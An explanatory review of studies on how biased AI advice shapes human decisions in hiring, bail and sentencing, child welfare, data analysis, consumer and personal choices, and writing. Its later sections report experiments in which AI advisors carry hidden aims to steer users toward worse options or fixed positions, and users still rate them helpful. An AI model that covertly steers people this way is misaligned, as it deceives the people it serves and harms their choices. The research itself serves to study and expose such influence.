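A tool may be biased against people of a particular race, age or ethnic group, and its user may have biases about the same people. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested a simple version of this problem by giving people racially skewed advice about equally qualified job applicants.

### The hiring experiment

The 528 participants, all living in the United States, screened applicants for 16 jobs. Eight were high-status jobs paying roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager. The other eight were low-status, paying $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, participants had four minutes to read a description and five résumés and choose three men to interview. Of the four qualified applicants, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic.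 The fifth applicant was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants.

ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories. Forty other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four histories with the most similar ratings for each job. They then added names and club memberships that indicated each applicant's race.

Each participant screened applicants in four rounds, the first without advice. The other three rounds came in random order and showed simulated AI recommendations beside the résumés. In the neutral condition, the simulated AI recommended one white and one non-white applicant. In the severely skewed condition, it recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate skew, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés for the same jobs, then had the simulated AI recommend white applicants at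 the rate the models favoured them. Other participants saw a skew of the same size in favour of non-white applicants.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose three people from two white and two non-white applicants, and so always favoured one group. The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured white applicants.

| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
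|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate skew towards white applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate skew towards non-white applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe skew towards white applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe skew towards non-white applicants | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With a severe skew, the pass-through was 81 percentage points for high-status jobs (90.4 minus 9.3) and 71 for low-status jobs. With a moderate skew, the AI's rates differed by 47 points for high-status jobs and the participants' by 50. That is a pass-through ratio of 1.06, compared with 0.90 for low-status jobs. The excess over 1 is probably due to chance. The moderate figures are less certain because the researchers found an error in some of the neutral and moderate recommendations and dropped 429 of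 1,955 trials.

These figures describe which group got two of the three interviews. An individual applicant's chances changed less, because each group always got at least one interview. A white applicant for a high-status job had a 95 per cent chance of an interview when the AI severely favoured white applicants and a 55 per cent chance when it severely favoured the other group. This 40-point difference is still large for people with equally good résumés.

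The pass-through is about twice as high as in the pension experiment, probably because the applicants were so alike. Participants who saw no difference between them had nothing to weigh against the recommendation and could use it to break the tie. As with the doctor's scans, a skewed tool should have less influence when the choice is clear, such as when one applicant is much better than the others. But recruiters often choose among many similar résumés, and ties are where a skew can do the most harm without anyone making an obviously bad choice.

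In the University of Washington's summary of the study, Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases unless these were obvious. But even when the skew was severe, and participants could see on one screen that the AI recommended both men from one group and neither from the other, most of them still followed it. An earlier experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, was more encouraging. Its 260 participants judged German and Turkish applicants and, according to Wilson and colleagues, relied less on the AI when they noticed its bias.

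Neither experience of hiring nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a detectable difference to participants' choices. Participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced less, but a severe skew towards non-white applicants for high-status jobs still made them about 45 points less likely to favour white applicants than they had been without AI.

### What the association test changed

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the applicants, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when a racial category and a social status category share a key. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

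Participants who screened applicants before taking the test tended to favour white applicants more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, this difference was smaller or reversed. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black and Hispanic applicants was about 13 points higher in this group. In the comparison with Asian applicants, the change came from low-status jobs, where the preference for Asian applicants was about 13 points lower. The university's summary reports a 13 per cent drop in bias, but for Asian applicants this meant fewer interviews for low-paid work.

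The evidence is also weak. The test for an overall change in the pattern across the two kinds of job was significant (p = 0.006), but no comparison between two particular groups was. Participants' scores on the association test did not predict their choices, so any effect may come from being reminded of stereotypes, and a simpler exercise might do that equally well.

Wilson and colleagues also found no significant change in how closely people followed the AI. A shift in people's own preferences can leave the pass-through unchanged. Suppose 80 per cent of recruiters favour white applicants when a tool leans that way and 30 per cent do when it leans the other way. If training lowers both figures by 13 points, to 67 and 17 per cent, the difference between them is still 50 points. The training would have changed the recruiters' own skew but not how much the tool influenced them.

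### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice more often when it matches what one already believes, including stereotypes. It can create a skew between groups even when the advice has none. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts poor performance for ten in every hundred teachers, whatever their ethnicity. If head teachers accept 60 per cent of these predictions for minority teachers and 40 per cent for others, they will wrongly mark down six in every hundred minority teachers and four in every hundred others.

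Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in the first experiment, where participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

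The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was similar in size whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert. This suggests that the problem comes from how people use advice in general, and that replacing a human advisor with a machine would not remove it.

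The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants also had different training and work from those in the earlier experiment, so the timing may not be the reason.

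The hiring experiment shows no clear selective adherence either. For high-status jobs, a severe skew towards white applicants, which fits the American stereotype, moved choices 41 points from the level without AI, and the opposite skew moved them 40. For low-status jobs, a skew that fit the stereotype moved choices 28 points from the level without AI, and one that went against it moved them 43. Measured from the level with neutral advice, these low-status shifts were 40 and 31 points respectively.

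Participants who said that the recommendations were not important to them showed something like the reverse of selective adherence. A severe skew that fitted the stereotype changed their choices by only 4 points on average, compared with 49 points for one that went against it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a further test, but it fits the explanation that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc give for the civil servants. If both are right, people on the watch for a known prejudice may resist it and still absorb a skew that nobody has warned them about. (Skewed advice about Black and Muslim men also swayed people in an emergency-response experiment, though how it was worded made a difference.)

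People can also respond unequally to a numerical score. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) had members of the public predict whether criminal defendants would break the conditions of their pretrial release. Seeing an algorithm's risk score led participants to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. Green and Chen call this "disparate interactions". Participants were less accurate than the algorithm even when they could see its score, and they judged both their own accuracy and the algorithm's poorly.

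An audit that checked only whether the tool gave equal scores to equally risky Black and white defendants would miss this kind of skew, which arises only when people use the scores.

### How judges use risk scores

American courts have used risk scores for decades, so researchers can look for the same effects in real decisions. The scores usually predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence, and many come with a recommendation. Researchers can't normally assign the recommendations at random, but they can compare defendants just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes, since these defendants should otherwise be similar.

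*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The 62 judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. They agreed with the algorithm in 82 per cent of cases overall, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because it recommended release for 84 per cent of defendants and judges would have released most of them anyway. The release rate fell by only about 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The displayed risk score also rose at that cutoff, so even this figure combines the effects of the recommendation and the higher score.

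Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk level it is based on. Kentucky's judges already had access to defendants' risk levels when a June 2011 law added a recommendation not to demand money bail from those at low or moderate risk. Scores of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

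After the change, defendants just on the moderate side of the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just on the high side. The gap had already been 6.5 points before the change, because defendants on the moderate side had a milder label and fewer of them had a previous felony conviction. The recommendation therefore accounts for the other 6.2 points, or as little as 4.6 if some judges ignored the risk levels until the law required them to be considered. That effect is small in absolute terms, but only 16 per cent of defendants just on the high side avoided money bail, so the recommendation raised the rate by 30 to 40 per cent.

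Albright also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so the risk level gave them no new information. Yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation shares the blame with whoever designed it. If so, a judge can absorb a tool's skew without believing that the tool is right.

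More than half of the Kentucky law's initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). The article also describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. This looks like selective adherence, but the judges knew more about the defendants than the score contained, so the pattern alone does not establish why they treated them differently.

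### Sentencing and the young

Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Low-scoring defendants received a recommendation for an alternative to prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Defendants who scored just low enough to receive one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

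The scores counted heavily against defendants under 23, because young people are more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older ones. It actually rose by 4 points, a little over a quarter of that amount. Young defendants' sentences lengthened by 12 per cent relative to those of older defendants, slightly less than a quarter of the 53 per cent that full compliance would have produced.

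Judges have long been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less blameworthy, so this lean was not a mistake about reoffending. A score that only predicts future crime doesn't account for blame, which gave the judges a long-standing reason to resist it in these cases. Most participants in advice experiments have no such reason. The judges' resistance worked against public safety, or at least against the tool's stated aim, because age was among its most useful predictors. The scores did not produce a clear fall in reoffending.

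Black defendants also had substantially higher scores than white defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the tool widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. One reason for the result is that judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had the scores. Racial gaps did widen in the courts that responded most strongly to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

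A statewide average can hide courts where the skew has a large effect. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that some judges followed the scores much more closely than others.

### Child-welfare screeners

Child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score that predicts the risk to the child when deciding which calls to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied their decisions when a technical fault caused the system to display some scores incorrectly. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They apparently noticed that the score did not fit what they knew about the family.

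This performance is better than in many of the medical studies, but a miscalculated score can conflict with the facts of a single case, while a small skew against one group rarely does.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions by staff who were advised by an algorithm on which children's cases to investigate. If the algorithm had decided alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated would have been 20 per cent. With staff making the decisions, it was 9 per cent. In interviews, staff said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm could not take into account.

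The weight staff gave the algorithm depends on the gap their decisions would have had without it. If they would have had no gap, the weight is 9/20, or 0.45. If they would have had a gap of 5 per cent, the weight is (9 − 5) / (20 − 5), or 0.27. If they would have had a gap of 9 per cent, the algorithm might have had no influence. A smaller gap than the algorithm's shows that staff did not copy it, but not whether they would have treated families more equally without it. A gap between groups is also not necessarily an error, because the families' circumstances may differ.

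### Why laboratory and field figures differ

The hiring experiment gives a pass-through of 71 to 81 points for severe skews. In the courts, crossing a cutoff changed decisions by about 5 to 14 points, and in Virginia about a quarter of the skew against young defendants carried over into sentences. These figures measure slightly different things. Defendants on either side of a cutoff are usually almost identical, but judges may have firm views about bail for people like them, whereas the hiring participants had little reason to prefer any of the four applicants.

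Professionals also have information that the tool lacks. In the bail study, judges received a report that could mention mental illness, homelessness or a threat to a witness, none of which entered the score. Such information can correct a skew, but most judges used it badly. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

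The remaining tenth of judges did better than the algorithm, although they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of whether human review is working. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, only about a third of all the judges had smaller racial gaps in their release decisions than the algorithm did, and accurate judges were more likely to be in this group.

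Accountability can push people towards the advice or away from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Judges risk public blame if someone they release against a recommendation commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a person they detained would have committed one. Virginia judges described the same imbalance to Stevenson and Doleac. Public scrutiny may therefore increase the influence of a tool that leans towards detention, while a recommendation to release gives judges some protection from blame. The hiring participants faced no such consequences, so their results cannot show which way accountability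 would have moved them.

Experience with a tool seems to matter more than years in the job. The hiring participants finished in about 25 minutes, whereas judges used their scores for years, and the scores' influence faded over time in both Kentucky and Virginia. Years on the bench did not predict whether a bail judge would do better than the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, which suggests that some kinds of experience may make judges' decisions worse.

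The last difference is the judge's own skew. Without AI, the hiring participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates, so they had little skew of their own for the AI's to add to or offset. Real employers may differ. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. The hiring participants may also have been more careful about race than they would be at work, because the résumés drew attention to it.

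Suppose judges detain members of one group 10 percentage points more often than equally risky members of another, and give a tool's recommendations a weight of 0.4. The table shows the gap in detention rates after they start using tools with different skews.

| Gap in the tool's recommendations | Gap in final decisions | Change from before the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points against the group | 14 points | 4 points wider |
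| 10 points against the group | 10 points | none |
| No gap | 6 points | 4 points narrower |
| 10 points in the group's favour | 2 points | 8 points narrower |

In all four cases the judges respond equally strongly to the tool. The second tool seems to have no effect only because its skew matches the judges' own. Replacing it with an unskewed tool would cut the gap from 10 points to 6.

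## Advice on questions with no checkable answer

Judges who use risk scores eventually learn whether the people they released came back to court, but many professional decisions never produce such feedback. For example, one analyst may judge a farm by its harvest per hectare and another by its harvest per pound spent, and they can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. If an AI always recommends harvest per hectare, no later outcome will prove it wrong.

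### Why people find such a skew hard to resist

People can often correct an error. In the tissue-sample task, they could count the cells, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback removed most of a chatbot's influence. Neither remedy is available when both options are defensible.

People also have less reason to resist advice on questions with no checkable answer. In the signal detection model, advice has the most effect on borderline cases, where a person's own evidence favors neither option. A choice between two sound methods is borderline for anyone without a strong preference, so even a weak recommendation may decide it.

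An advisor that favours one of two sound options can also argue for it using only true statements. It can list the strengths of that option and leave out those of the other, and anyone who checks its statements one by one will find nothing wrong. An advisor defending a wrong answer must usually say something false or omit a fact that would settle the matter, and people sometimes notice, as some of the students did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

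The skew shows up only when someone compares many decisions. Suppose reasonable analysts would split evenly between two methods. An unbiased AI would recommend the same method in six consecutive projects only about 3 per cent of the time, so an analyst whose AI did this might become suspicious. If the AI recommended one method 70 per cent of the time, she would need about 25 projects before the pattern was two standard errors from an even split. She may face that choice only a few times a year, and she probably doesn't know how her colleagues would split.

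### The expert-analyst trial

People who delegate work to an AI usually assume that they still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In this view, the AI writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a randomised trial of this assumption in October 2026.

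Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing caused another, took part in the trial. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code on request. They analysed Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service that farms could choose to join. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

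The work involved four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | Options | Why the choice can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | Advice may raise both harvests and spending |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Farms that joined may have differed from the others beforehand |
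| Farms covered | Full membership, or enrolled farms only | Farms that volunteered may benefit more than the rest would |
| Weighting | By production, or one vote per farm | Large and small farms may respond differently |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | – |

Neither levels adjustment nor difference-in-differences is simply the right way to estimate a service's effect on farm productivity. Levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with similar farms outside the service. If better-run farms were more likely to join, and the records don't show how well a farm is run, the estimate includes productivity the farms already had. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time, which removes any constant advantage. But if farms joined after a bad year and would have recovered anyway, this method counts their recovery as an effect of the service.

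For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants didn't know the agent had an assigned side.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Because fair coins determined which options the agent favoured, this corresponds to a pass-through of 72 percentage points. That is close to the figures for severe skews in the hiring experiment, although the analysts had much more time and were choosing between methods in their own profession.

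凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

### Whether the analysts had views of their own

Much of the agent's influence probably came from speaking first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that in 77 per cent of decisions the agent stated its side before the participant had taken a position. Many participants probably had no opinion at that point. In 39 per cent of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

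KIberblick compares this to anchoring, a bias in which the first number or proposal in a discussion pulls later judgments towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. The film questions in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues may be a closer comparison, because many participants also had no answer of their own.

Participants who did take a side before seeing the agent's advice switched 60 per cent of the time when the advice contradicted their view, compared with about 7 per cent when it matched. The 60 per cent is a rough figure, because the advice came first in most of the 200 analytical decisions, leaving only about 46 in which a participant could have taken a side beforehand. Still, these participants kept their view in 40 per cent of disagreements, whereas participants overall went against the advice in only 14 per cent of decisions.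 Forming a view beforehand may have made them less likely to follow the advice, or they may have formed views on the questions they knew best.

Some analysts may have gone along with the agent to save time, and the trial cannot distinguish them from those the agent persuaded. An analyst who thinks two methods are equally good loses nothing by accepting whichever one the agent has started to use, but her choice can still determine what happens to the cooperative's advisory service.

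### From the method to the recommendation

The agent's lean had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). A simple comparison of two groups of 25 has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the trial was too small to measure an effect of this size precisely.

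By this stage, participants could also check the agent's advice against their own estimate of the service's effect and the size of effect the board wanted. The agent's lean appeared to make them 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their estimate, but this result was also uncertain (p = 0.11).

However, the earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the recommendation. Suppose the service raises operating costs by 5 per cent and the harvest per hectare by 6 per cent, well above the board's minimum. Yield per operating cost then rises by only about 1 per cent. An agent that persuades the analyst to use one of these measures does not need to argue about the recommendation, because she can reach it by comparing her own estimate with the board's minimum.

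In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation from the four coin flips alone. They were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis included only 50 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the coin flips contained no information about the farms or the analysts.

This may also explain how a manager could review the finished report and miss the agent's influence. The recommendation follows from the estimate, and a competent analyst could defend each step in the estimate. Turner makes a similar point about analyses that look sound but depend on choices the analysts barely considered.

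### How far the trial generalises

The researchers told the agent to take a side, which ordinary users rarely do. But a model without such instructions may still favour one side. KIberblick reports that, in a separate check, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. It might argue for them less one-sidedly than the agents in the trial did, in which case fewer analysts would follow its advice.

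If analysts followed the agent's advice 86 per cent of the time on each of four analytical choices, independently, 55 per cent of them (0.86⁴) would make all four choices its way. If they tossed coins, about 6 per cent would. Ten teams that had all taken the same advice could therefore report similar estimates and appear to have confirmed one another's work. 凤凰网 says the researchers warn of such false consensus, including in AI safety reviews, where organisations want independent opinions.

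The setting may have made participants easier to sway. They were experienced in the method but new to farming, and almost a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist might have firm reasons for preferring one measure of productivity, as judges in Virginia had for resisting scores that counted against the young. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and no real farms depended on the outcome.

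The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so the registration cannot show that they fixed their methods before seeing results from about a third of the sample. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large to depend much on small changes in the analysis. Late registration is more of a concern for borderline results, but the 17-point effect on the recommendation was not significant under the plan, so the timing did not make it look stronger.

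A small group did the same task without AI. Of their analyses, 55 per cent had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. The group was too small for a precise comparison, but an organisation that banned the agent to remove one shared skew might get many more coding errors. Analysts working without the agent would also have skews, but these would probably differ from person to person and partly cancel out across many projects.

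### An advisor with a hidden aim

The agent in the analyst trial had no reason to favour a bad option. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an advisor the aim of favouring one in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, an experiment published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design.

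The 233 participants rated options in everyday decisions before and after talking to an AI. Some decisions concerned money, such as which fitness tracker, weight-loss medication or online clothing platform to choose. Others were emotional, such as how to respond to a fight with a close friend or criticism at work. Each decision had one option that was best for the scenario and three worse ones. The worse purchases included a product that did not exist, one that promised too much and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. The worse responses to personal problems were avoidance, venting without reflection and self-blame.

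One version of the advisor was neutral. A second had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the person to one particular worse option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best. A third had the same aim and was also given a set of established influence tactics.

The hidden aim made the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times as high. If 10 per cent of people would prefer a worse option after talking to a neutral advisor, multiplying those odds by eight would raise the share to 47 per cent. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

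Adding influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. People may have found obvious tactics off-putting, or an AI that talks with someone at length may say persuasive things without being told how. Banning specific manipulative techniques would therefore leave much of the effect in place.

Most participants still called the advisors helpful. In the financial scenarios, 97.5 per cent said this of the neutral advisor, and 86.8 and 78.9 per cent said it of the two with a hidden aim. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 87.2 per cent for the neutral advisor and 86.5 and 75.6 per cent for the other two. The advisors with a hidden aim were rated lower, so people were at least somewhat sensitive to the quality of the advice. But a company that surveyed its users and found 86 per cent satisfied could not tell whether its advisor was neutral or was steering people to worse options.

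The experiment probably gave the advisors better conditions than most AI systems have, because each conversation lasted at least ten turns and the advisors had a profile of the participant's personality. Participants stated preferences about invented situations, and some might have looked up the fitness tracker first if the purchase had been real. But other people take medical or personal advice from a chatbot without checking it elsewhere.

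### Skew in suggested text

In both of these experiments, people asked for advice and knew they were getting it. A writing assistant can put a skew directly into someone's text. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text favouring one answer. The posts moved towards the assistant's position, and so did the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards.

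A writer may accept a suggested sentence just to finish a paragraph, without agreeing with a recommendation or even recognising one. If she later reads the sentence as her own opinion, she could change her mind without having considered the question.

In two follow-up experiments reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), autocomplete suggestions again moved attitudes towards the AI's position. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) note in their review of this research in *Contaminated Collaboration* that most participants did not realise they had been influenced. Warning people about the assistant's skew, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. A writer who has been warned knows to be careful, but she still has to work out how her opinion would have developed without the suggestions.

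### Gender skew in student writing

Hossain and colleagues measured the skew both in the assistant and in the text people wrote with it, so their experiment can be used to estimate how much of the assistant's skew passed into the text. They asked 123 students at an English-medium university to read a short biography of a recent graduate and write a career plan of at least 200 words. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Students wrote without AI, with a neutral chatbot, or with one secretly instructed to suggest stereotypically male careers for men and stereotypically female careers for women. Those with a chatbot had to send it at least three prompts but wrote the final text themselves.

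A classifier then labelled each sentence "agentic" (describing goals, independence or achievement) or "communal" (describing warmth, cooperation or relationships). The researchers also had each version of the AI write career plans alone. The table shows the percentage of agentic sentences.

| Who wrote the plan | Plans for men | Plans for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI alone | 61.0 | 59.1 | 1.9 |
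| Skewed AI alone | 63.1 | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| Students without AI | 75.0 | 63.2 | 11.7 |
| Students with neutral AI | 67.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| Students with skewed AI | 72.3 | 48.1 | 24.2 |

Switching from the neutral AI to the skewed one widened the gap by 32.4 points in the AI's own plans and by 21.0 points in the students' plans, a pass-through of 0.65. With about 20 essays per group, the true pass-through could be anywhere from about a quarter to all of the skew. The AI's own plans also only approximate what students saw, since each student wrote different prompts.

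The skewed assistant widened the gap by only 12.5 points relative to students who had no AI. This figure is smaller because students writing alone already described men in more agentic terms. The neutral assistant may have reduced that skew, though the experiment was too small to establish this.

The change came almost entirely from the plans for women. Students with the skewed assistant recommended mostly female occupations to 70 per cent of the women, compared with 15 per cent for students with the neutral one. The share of men given mostly male recommendations rose only from 62 to 74 per cent. Students with the neutral assistant also showed a lean, recommending mostly male occupations to about 60 per cent of both men and women. A test that only compared the two sexes would not detect this lean, because it was the same for both.

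Most of the participants were men, but the result was similar when the researchers analysed the men alone. They tested only one AI model. They also used American employment figures to decide which occupations were mostly male or female, although the students were in Bangladesh. They could therefore have misclassified some jobs, but this would not affect the results for agentic wording.

Other research on writing gives mixed results. Hossain and colleagues describe an experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) in which students' writing picked up no gender skew from an assistant, probably because its suggestions had no measurable skew. In another experiment, by Baumler and Daumé (2026), stories kept their gender stereotypes even when the AI suggested words that went against them. Writers may have used the suggestions selectively, or single words may not have been enough to change a story.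 Either way, an assistant may add to a writer's own skew more easily than it can offset it.

### Political lean in chat

People have a stronger reason to resist skewed advice on politics than on farm statistics or career plans, because many already have a side. In *Biased LLMs can influence political decision-making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), participants talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot while they formed opinions on political topics or divided public money between uses. Those who talked with a liberal or conservative chatbot still shifted their opinions and allocations towards its politics, even when they supported the other party. Participants who knew more about AI were influenced somewhat less, but the association was weak.

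The chatbot's influence on opposing partisans is hard to explain by selective adherence, since the chatbot contradicted their politics. Many political questions are so detailed that even committed voters have no ready answer, and party loyalty may do little to protect them from influence on those questions. They might have resisted the chatbot more on issues they cared about.

The researchers gave these chatbots fixed political instructions. Ordinary chatbots may have less effect if they adapt to the user, as ChatGPT did in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues. The political experiments therefore measure how far a chatbot with a firm lean can move its users, rather than how far existing products do.

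### What people knew about the influence

The experiments differed in what participants could see. The analysts could read the agent's arguments but did not know that a coin flip had determined which side it argued. The students could read every suggestion but saw only one biography, so they could not compare how the AI described a man and a woman. Participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues were offered a worse option, which they could in principle have recognised as worse.

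| AI | How it favoured an option | Effect | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Argued openly for one side | 72 points between opposite leans | Nobody suspected that its side was fixed in advance |
| Career-plan assistant | Suggested different careers and wording for men and women | About 65% of the added gap in wording | No student reported anything unusual |
| Advisor with a hidden aim | Steered people to a worse option | Up to 38 points compared with a neutral advisor | Some participants suspected ulterior motives |

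These effects are on different scales, but if the analysts would have split evenly without an agent, each lean moved 36 per cent of their decisions, close to the largest shift that the hidden aim produced. An honest argument for a defensible option can apparently influence people about as much as a deliberate attempt to lead them to a worse one. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks were so different, and because it is presumably harder to persuade someone to choose a bad product than a sound method.

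Some participants became suspicious, but only where the AI recommended something worse. Bad options can leave clues, such as a product that sounds too good or a subscription that is hard to cancel. The analysts had no such clue, because the agent's recommendations were reasonable. Skews that do less harm in each case may therefore last longer.

The students knew that the AI had influenced them. On a five-point scale, those with the skewed assistant rated its influence on their writing at 3.9 and on their career recommendation at 3.5. Students with the neutral assistant rated its influence slightly higher, at 4.1 and 3.7. Knowing that they had used an AI's ideas did not help students tell whether those ideas were skewed.

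The evidence on the analysts' awareness is more ambiguous. When they explained their choices after the task, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. But professionals who have to justify a method normally give reasons for it and don't list who suggested it. Some of the arguments were presumably standard ones for that method, though this doesn't explain very well why some answers repeated the agent almost word for word.

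Participants' ratings of ownership are better evidence. Of the participants, 52 per cent considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. They may have been right, since the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was uncertain. They also remembered most of their decisions correctly. But they seem to have missed how much the agent's earlier choices had determined the result. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

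The estate agents who denied that the asking price had swayed them gave similar accounts. According to The Transmitter, they said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. People can usually find good reasons for a decision after making it, and when both options are defensible, those reasons will also be true.

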